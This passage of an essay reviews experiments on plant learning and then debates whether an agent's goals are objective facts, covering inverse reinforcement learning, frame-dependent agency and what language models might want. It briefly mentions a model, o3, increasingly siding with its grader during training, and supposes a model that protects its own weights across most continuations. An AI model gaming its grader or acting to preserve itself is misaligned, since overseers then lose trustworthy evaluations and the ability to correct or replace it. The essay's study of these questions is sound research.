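Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's experiment couldn't have detected learning because the seedlings didn't reliably follow the light. For the fan to come to trigger a response, the light must first trigger it reliably, as food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. The researchers suspected that stray light had made Markel's seedlings less reliable, since the tubes stood closer together in a smaller chamber. Their own seedlings had also followed the light less reliably, and shown no learning, when trained outside the plants' daytime.

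Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that the inconsistent growth made learning harder to detect, but argued that the perfect response of 2016 was more surprising. Each seedling had received only an hour of light at a time, and the light did not always come from the same side. Experiments on how plants bend toward light usually last at least three hours, with the lamp always on the same side. In *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, bending has barely begun after an hour. The lamps in the Y-shaped tubes also shone mostly from above, and a seedling that circles as it grows could easily have ended up in the other arm many hours later.

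Markel compared images of the two set-ups and concluded that most of the apparent difference in background light came from the cameras. Markel also used a different variety of pea, because the original wasn't available, and fans rated at 10,000 revolutions per minute instead of 5,000. Neither change seems likely to remove an ability to learn, though the new variety might respond less strongly to light.

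The replication is weak evidence that peas can't learn, because the light didn't steer them reliably. But it is a serious problem for the original claim, which was convincing only because all the controls grew toward where the light had last been. The next step should therefore be to repeat the control condition, which needs no fan. If an hour of light can't reliably determine which way a pea grows many hours later, the maze can't test whether peas learn. A laboratory that gets a reliable response could then add the fan.

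No independent laboratory appears to have reproduced the pea result since. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of experiments on associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s. Some had positive results, but nobody had replicated those either.

### Tomatoes and counting Mimosas

Newer studies have tried other stimuli and other measures. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* paired ultrasound with drought in one short training period. Five days later, one stimulus alone produced the same gene activity as the other, which the researchers interpreted as an association. To support that, they would need a control group that received ultrasound and drought at unrelated times, to rule out pseudo-conditioning. A change in gene activity also isn't a change in behavior, so we would still need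 to know whether a trained plant behaves differently when it detects the ultrasound.

The time-lapse recordings of Mimosa come from an experiment by Vishton and Bartosh, who gave the plants two days with 12 hours of light, then a day of complete darkness, and repeated this for 74 days. They measured movement between midnight and six in the morning, when it was always dark. After about two weeks, the plants moved more during these hours before a lit day than before a dark one. To find out whether the plants were counting lit days or tracking a 72-hour cycle, the researchers shortened the days to 20 hours, and later changed their length at random.

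With 20-hour days, the plants again moved more before lit days, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' own test of those early hours. With random day lengths, the pattern held only for days of 12 to 24 hours, a range the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that shorter periods of light were too brief for the plants to register and that longer cycles exceeded their memory. That is possible, but they chose this explanation after seeing which data fit, so testing it requires a new experiment.

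The plants could also have been responding to a simpler cue than number, which is how much light they had recently received. They had received 24 hours of light in the two days before a dark day, but only 12 in the two days before either kind of lit day. A plant with larger reserves after two lit days might move differently without counting anything. Vishton and Bartosh reply that this wouldn't explain why the pattern took two weeks to appear. However, the plants were also growing during that time, and there was no control group on a different schedule. The plants also touched one another, and the researchers measured the whole group's movement from pixel changes in the film, so a few plants could have produced the entire effect. Vishton and Bartosh recommend repeating the experiment with more controls.

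### Four different claims

In 2019 the botanist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues published an article against plant consciousness. According to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019), they argued that consciousness requires a structurally complex brain and that plants have nothing resembling one. They also denied that plants act intentionally, and attributed plants' useful behavior to responses that natural selection had built in. Gagliano answered that we can't uncritically apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants. That warning is fair, because a standard that comes from studying brains will naturally exclude anything without one, but doubts about the standard aren't evidence that plants are conscious.

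Other researchers defend plant cognition more broadly. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas defines intelligence as behavior that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime. Plants easily meet that definition because they grow differently depending on their circumstances. Trewavas also argues that networks of proteins in plant cells can work like the logic gates in a computer, which makes complex information processing possible without neurons. We can't tell from this which kinds of processing plants carry out. In 2019, the philosopher Paco Calvo, who also worked on the bean study, and Miguel Segundo-Ortin argued that plants are literally cognitive agents. They were replying to Fred Adams, who thinks that plants respond inflexibly and only to the here and now. Their case draws partly on reports of learning, so its strength depends on how reliable those reports are.

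Researchers in this dispute are often arguing about different things. Nobody disputes that plants respond adaptively. A shoot can bend toward a lamp and get more light without having learned anything. Learning requires that an individual's experience change its later responses. The evidence that plants do this is fairly good for habituation in Mimosa but poor for associative learning in peas.

Pursuing a goal is different from learning. A shoot shows persistence and plasticity without learning. If someone moves the lamp, the shoot bends in the new direction, and it can do this from many starting positions. Even a perfect result in the pea maze wouldn't have shown that the seedlings were pursuing light, because the lamp came on according to a timer, whatever they did. They could have learned to grow toward moving air, much as Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon pecked at a signal for food, without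 being sensitive to whether this brought them light.

None of these implies consciousness. Markel says that learning doesn't imply it, and *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* makes the same point about memory. People confuse learning with consciousness partly because some theorists treat an advanced, open-ended kind of associative learning as a sign of consciousness in animals. A pea plant that learned to associate a fan with a lamp would still fall far short of that standard.

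A survey suggests that many people judge plant intelligence as a whole rather than case by case. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* asked respondents about a series of plant behaviors, some chosen as examples of intelligence and others as examples of mere behavior. About 64 percent gave the same opinion throughout, and only two respondents distinguished the two kinds of example. This may reflect badly chosen examples as much as careless answers, but it is a good reason to decide what would count as learning, or as a goal, before looking at what the plants do.

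The deciding test of whether a plant has the goal of getting light could resemble Hershberger's experiment with chicks. A camera could track a shoot while a computer dimmed the lamp whenever the shoot bent toward it and brightened the lamp whenever the shoot bent away. A shoot that kept bending toward the lamp, and so kept losing light, would be following a built-in response that normally brings it more light. If the shoot gradually came to bend away, while control plants given the same changes in brightness regardless of their movements did not, its growth would depend on how much light that growth brought it.

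## Whether having a goal is a fact about the system or about the observer

Even if a shoot learned to bend away from a lamp that dimmed whenever the shoot came closer, a skeptic could say that "it wants light" is only our summary of how it moves. Other goals would fit the same movements, and we decided what counted as the plant, as an action and as success.

### Many goals for one behavior

Working out an agent's reward from its behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) which rewards make a given policy $\pi$ optimal. Let $R$ list the reward for being in each state, let $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ contain them for the actions that the policy picks. Later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The policy is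 optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy, so the condition means that a single departure from the policy would not increase that total. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. For a mouse that cares about nothing, running to the cheese and sleeping all day are both optimal.

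A goal that would fit any behavior doesn't help us predict what a system will do. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right ten times and takes the side with the cheese every time. If it has no goal, we have no reason to expect one sequence of choices more than another, so the probability of this one is 1 in 1,024. If it wants the cheese but picks the wrong side one time in ten, the probability is about 35 percent. The mouse's choices are therefore more than 350 times as likely if it wants the cheese.

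*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a stronger argument. It divides an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. A woman who always loses at chess to her nephew may want to win but plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. She may even care only about making the exact moves she makes. All three pairs of reward and planner produce the same games.

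We might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running any correct pair gives the agent's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. So for any pair $(p, R)$ that produces the behavior,

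$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. A sensible description of a person is probably longer. It would have to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture.

We can't even use simplicity to decide whether the agent wants something or its opposite. If we reverse the reward and also make the planner act on the negative of whatever reward it is given, the behavior stays the same in every environment. We can exclude the reversed pair by assuming that agents tend to bring about what they want, but this is an assumption about rationality, and we don't apply it to a gambler who keeps losing money. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many such assumptions,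 since they often agree about one another's goals.

The argument assumes an observer who already knows the agent's whole policy and can predict everything it will do. This is therefore a serious problem for someone building a machine to give people what they want, because the machine must identify which of their choices are mistakes. It is less of a problem for an evaluator who is still trying to predict a system. The degenerate pair just restates the policy, so an observer who has seen only part of the policy can't use the pair to predict the rest.

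### What experiments can recover

An experimenter can learn an agent's reward almost completely by changing what the agent's actions do, if the agent never makes mistakes. Amin and Singh (2016) reach this result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* after setting aside differences that don't affect any choice, such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each.

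The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Half of the candidates for the best state drop out each time. The worst state can be found in the same way. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state $s$ and taking a gamble, with probability $\alpha$ of the worst state and $1 - \alpha$ of the best. At the value of $\alpha$ where the agent has no preference,

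$$R(s) = \alpha R_{\min} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\max}$$

All the states can be tested at once. For 1,000 states, it takes about 10 experiments to find the best, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the rest to within 1 percent of the range.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tried changing only the walls of a maze with 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. Even the best single-maze method misjudged some square by more than 5 on average. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to identify the true rewards.

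Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its beliefs matter too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that always picks the treatment it believes is more likely to work. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half. Suppose the AI then has to treat patients who take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

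The AI has never seen how the other 60 percent respond once their blood pressure is good. It may believe that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, which gives overall success rates of 80 and 40 percent. Or it may believe the reverse, which gives 20 and 100 percent. Both beliefs fit the training data, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose. If more than two thirds of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would be better under every belief that fits the data, and we could predict that the AI won't choose treatment 0.

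Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI is told that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, we can't rule out any decision it might make. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities, but they widen if it pursues a proxy that only tends to go with health.

These are limits on what we can find out. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has doesn't conclude that the patient has neither. We need a different argument to show that there is no fact about a system's goal independent of an observer.

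### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, offer one. They start from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published in 2009, which they divide into four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behavior to them. Abel and colleagues argue that we can't check any of these without first making a choice that the system doesn't make for us. Together, these choices form a frame. The table applies the argument to a thermostat:

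| Condition | Choice that lets the thermostat pass | Choice that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Treat the metal strip and switch as one system | Treat them as parts of the heating system |
| Source of action | Look only at the switch and the heater, which the switch turns on | Include the room, whose temperature bends the strip |
| Goal | Count any outcome it reliably produces | Count only outcomes it would find another way to reach |
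| Adaptation | Count any change in output when the input changes | Count only changes in the rule that links input to output |

Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. They also discuss where the agent ends and the world begins, using the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the world. In a learning program, we can include the whole neural network in the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy counts as best.

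In the table, moving the boundary mostly changes which system we are asking about, and a switch naturally has different properties from a whole heating system. The choices about goals and adaptation instead set how strict our standard is for saying that a system has a goal. Whether someone is tall also depends on a standard, but their height in centimeters doesn't. Similarly, we don't need to choose a cutoff if we report how many ways a system can find to reach an outcome, instead of whether it "really" has a goal.

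Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They think a score shows only how well a system fits the framework we use to model it. They see a conflict in research that justifies talk of goals as useful but then treats a score as a measurement of something in the system. They would rather run realistic simulations with many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without assuming mental states. They acknowledge that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents.

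Simulations are a good way to study agents that respond to one another, which the formal scores handle badly. But someone still has to decide what to record, and we can't recognize persistence without some idea of what the system is persisting toward. A score can also be objective even though it describes how well two things fit. For example, it is an objective fact that salt dissolves in water and not in oil, even though whether it dissolves depends on the liquid.

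### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to avoid choosing between goals as hidden objects inside a system and goals as useful fictions. He compared beliefs and desires to an object's center of gravity, which nobody can find by taking the object apart but which is needed to predict whether it will tip over. He considered a pattern real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

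He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars, printed with different amounts of random noise. Suppose such a picture has 900 dots and each dot has a probability $q$ of being the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If we say "bars" and then list the exceptions as efficiently as possible, we need about

$$900 \left[ -q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q) \right]$$

bits. With 1 percent noise that is 73 bits, and with 25 percent it is 730. With 50 percent it is 900, so we save nothing and there is no pattern left to find.

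"It wants to win" describes a real pattern in a chess program's moves if the description saves us more work than it takes to list the moves it gets wrong. Two observers may prefer different descriptions, one shorter and the other more accurate. Daniel Dennett thought that if two sets of beliefs and desires explained everything a system did equally well, no deeper fact would make one of them the correct one.

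But most data contain many patterns. James McAllister criticized a related account by the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward for not explaining how to tell which patterns are evidence of something in the world. Compression alone doesn't solve this problem for goals. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" were about equally short descriptions of the CoinRun agent, and fit its behavior equally well, until the researchers moved the coin.

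### Goals and beliefs that a process can have

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the intentional stance that shows how many interpretations of a system are available. An observer invents an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is allowed if the system's behavior would make at least one success as likely as possible in that environment. The real environment doesn't matter, since a system can act rationally on false beliefs.

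Every system has an interpretation of this kind. For example, we can say that any system without randomness believes that any other action would permanently end its chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would ever be a useful explanation, but their mathematics doesn't exclude it. They call the lack of any way to rank interpretations a crucial limitation of their work.

Another of their examples shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it goes to room X, where pressing button A brings another success. If it fails, it goes to room Y, where only button B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. An agent that wants as many successes as possible should press A. An agent that wants at least one success should press B, because in room X it already has what it wanted. An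 observer who saw it press B, and assumed it wanted as many successes as possible, would wrongly conclude that it thought it was in room Y.

Looking inside the system excludes some interpretations. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require each internal state to stand for a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state of the world. Suppose the system has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then receives input $s$. Its next internal state must stand for the belief

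$$b'(h') \propto \sum_h \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)$$

where $\kappa$ gives the probability, in the system's supposed model of the world, of moving from hidden state $h$ to $h'$ and receiving $s$. This is Bayes's rule. Each action must also be the best one given the belief at the time.

One example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. If we interpret that number as the probability that the world is in one of two conditions, it changes exactly as Bayes's rule requires. The machine's output switches when the number reaches 0.1188, where an ideal agent would switch in a known decision problem. Matching both the belief updates and the decisions by accident is much harder than matching outputs alone. But other interpretations may also pass this test, and it is too strict for most real systems because it doesn't allow approximate reasoning. Othello-GPT updates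 its internal representation of the board well but not perfectly, so it would fail if we required exact beliefs about the board.

### Goals of a system's own

Other philosophers think a system's goals are facts about the system itself. According to the organizational view, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio defend in *Biological Autonomy* (2015), only systems that maintain themselves have goals of their own. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane. If the parts stop sustaining one another, the cell ceases to exist. This gives the cell a standard of success that no observer has to choose. A bacterium that swims toward a sugar it can't digest is making a mistake because the sugar doesn't help sustain it.

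The definition that Abel and colleagues started from belongs to this tradition, so its supporters would reject the claim that any standard for goals is arbitrary. A rock doesn't qualify as having goals because its existence doesn't depend on rolling downhill, and a thermostat doesn't qualify because its existence doesn't depend on keeping the room warm. A language model doesn't qualify either, because people supply its electricity and repair its hardware.

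However, living things also pursue goals that destroy them. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die after spawning. Defenders can answer that the bee's sting maintains the colony, but then they have to choose whether to draw the system's boundary around the bee or the colony. The view is also of limited use for predicting danger. A homing torpedo has no goals of its own on this account, but it is still dangerous to the ship it is tracking.

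In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a different threshold, requiring an agent's goals and actions to always depend on what that individual has learned and achieved, its abilities and its surroundings. They think single-celled organisms maintain themselves but don't meet this standard for agency, because their reactions depend on their species rather than their individual experience. Habituation in *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, makes that less certain. The paper also concludes that the language models of the time weren't agents, but that adding a memory of past experiences and tools for acting on the world might produce one. AI agents that keep notes from one job to the next now come closer to that combination.

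In a 2022 paper on what he calls a "technological approach to mind everywhere", the biologist Michael Levin argues that agency comes in degrees, with no threshold, and that we have to find out by experiment how much a system has, whether it consists of neurons, other tissue or machinery. He ranks systems by the simplest way to change what they do. We have to rebuild a clock's parts to change what it does, but we can reset a thermostat's target, reward a dog or give a person a reason.

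One of Levin's main examples is the flatworm, which can regrow a whole body from a piece. His laboratory briefly disrupted the electrical signals between cells in such pieces, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although their DNA was unchanged. Levin interprets this as rewriting the target that the cells work toward. On this view, a useful experiment is to change the target and leave the details to the cells. But a lasting change is not enough to show that the cells have a target, since a light switch also stays where someone puts it. Researchers would need to disturb regrowth in many ways and find that the cells still reach the two-headed shape by different routes.

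### What a language model might want

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) brings this disagreement to language models. It approaches the question through interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behavior. On this view, even a model whose mechanism we know has desires if some set of desires explains its outputs better than rivals such as "it continues the text in the most likely way".

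In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein argued, partly from research on language models' internals, that the models meet the main conditions for representing the world. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act. The later evidence that o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training continued bears on that second question, because a stable disposition requires, in part, a preference that lasts across tasks.

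In a 2023 paper on role play, Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared language models with people playing Twenty Questions. A person chooses an object at the start, but a language model may answer every question consistently without having chosen anything. If we generate its last answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them fitting its earlier answers. In that case, there was no fact about which object it had in mind. This is a reason to doubt that a goal expressed in one conversation is a fact about the model, because the goal could similarly belong to a character that the model might have played differently.

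A model's behavior in one continuation may depend on the character it happens to adopt, which is a reason to generate many continuations before attributing a goal, but not to reject goals in general. If a model protects its weights in 95 of 100 continuations and across many kinds of task, the choice of character explains little of that behavior. In a game of twenty questions, a model that reasons in writing may also choose its object in that reasoning, and its later answers can then depend on that choice. We still have to specify which system has the goal. It could be the trained network, one conversation, or an agent made up of the network, its instructions and its files. If removing one file removes the goal, the goal belonged to that agent and not to the network alone.

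### Do some frames predict better?

A passenger walks toward the front of a train at 5 kilometers per hour while the train moves at 100. Someone on the platform measures 105. Neither measurement is a matter of opinion, and each observer can work out the other's result:

$$v_{\text{platform}} = v_{\text{train}} + 100$$

Abel and colleagues' conclusion, even if entirely correct, doesn't imply Rajcic and Søgaard's. Velocity also depends on a frame, and we can still measure it. Similarly, anyone who states their boundary, variables and standard can give an answer about a system's goals that others can check.

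The comparison with physics is imperfect because nobody has found a general rule for converting a judgment of agency from one frame to another. The train and the platform are equally good frames for doing physics, but some descriptions of a system are much better than others at predicting what happens when we intervene, which helps the realist. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but they leave the question open.

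If we hold an ice pack against a thermostat in a warm room, the thermostat turns on the heating and makes the room hotter. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts this only if we add that the thermostat has a false belief about the room. The thermostat would also switch on a heater rewired to cool the room, and so fail Kenton and colleagues' test. "It closes the switch when its metal strip is cold" predicts both results. A person trying to keep warm would remove the ice pack and, after a few cold minutes, turn off the rewired heater. We can predict this from the person's goal, but not from any short rule about strips and switches. Observers have to accept these results whatever frame they started with.

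To make this comparison precise, we can score a description $F$ by how probable it made the behavior $b_i$ that followed each intervention $i$:

$$S(F) = \sum_i w_i \log P_F(b_i \mid i)$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each intervention matters. As a made-up example, suppose "it wants the coin" gives the CoinRun agent's behavior a probability of 0.95 on ordinary levels and 0.2 on levels where the coin has moved, while "it wants to go right" gives it 0.9 and 0.8. The second description then scores higher if levels with moved coins get more than about 4 percent of the weight.

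Once we have fixed the weights and the descriptions to compare, which description does best depends on the system. But we choose the weights, so a game designer who never moves the coin and a safety tester who moves it in half the levels can correctly prefer different descriptions. We also have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description, and the best description may be one that nobody thought to include. Bellot and colleagues show that we can't predict from any amount of past behavior what a system will do after a change whose nature the system doesn't know.

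Finally, two descriptions may predict the same result for every intervention anyone could carry out. Dennett would say there is then nothing left to disagree about. But Moreno and Mossio's view implies that a perfect simulation of a bacterium, running on a computer that people keep switched on, would have no goals of its own, even though it would do everything in its simulated pond that a real bacterium does in water.
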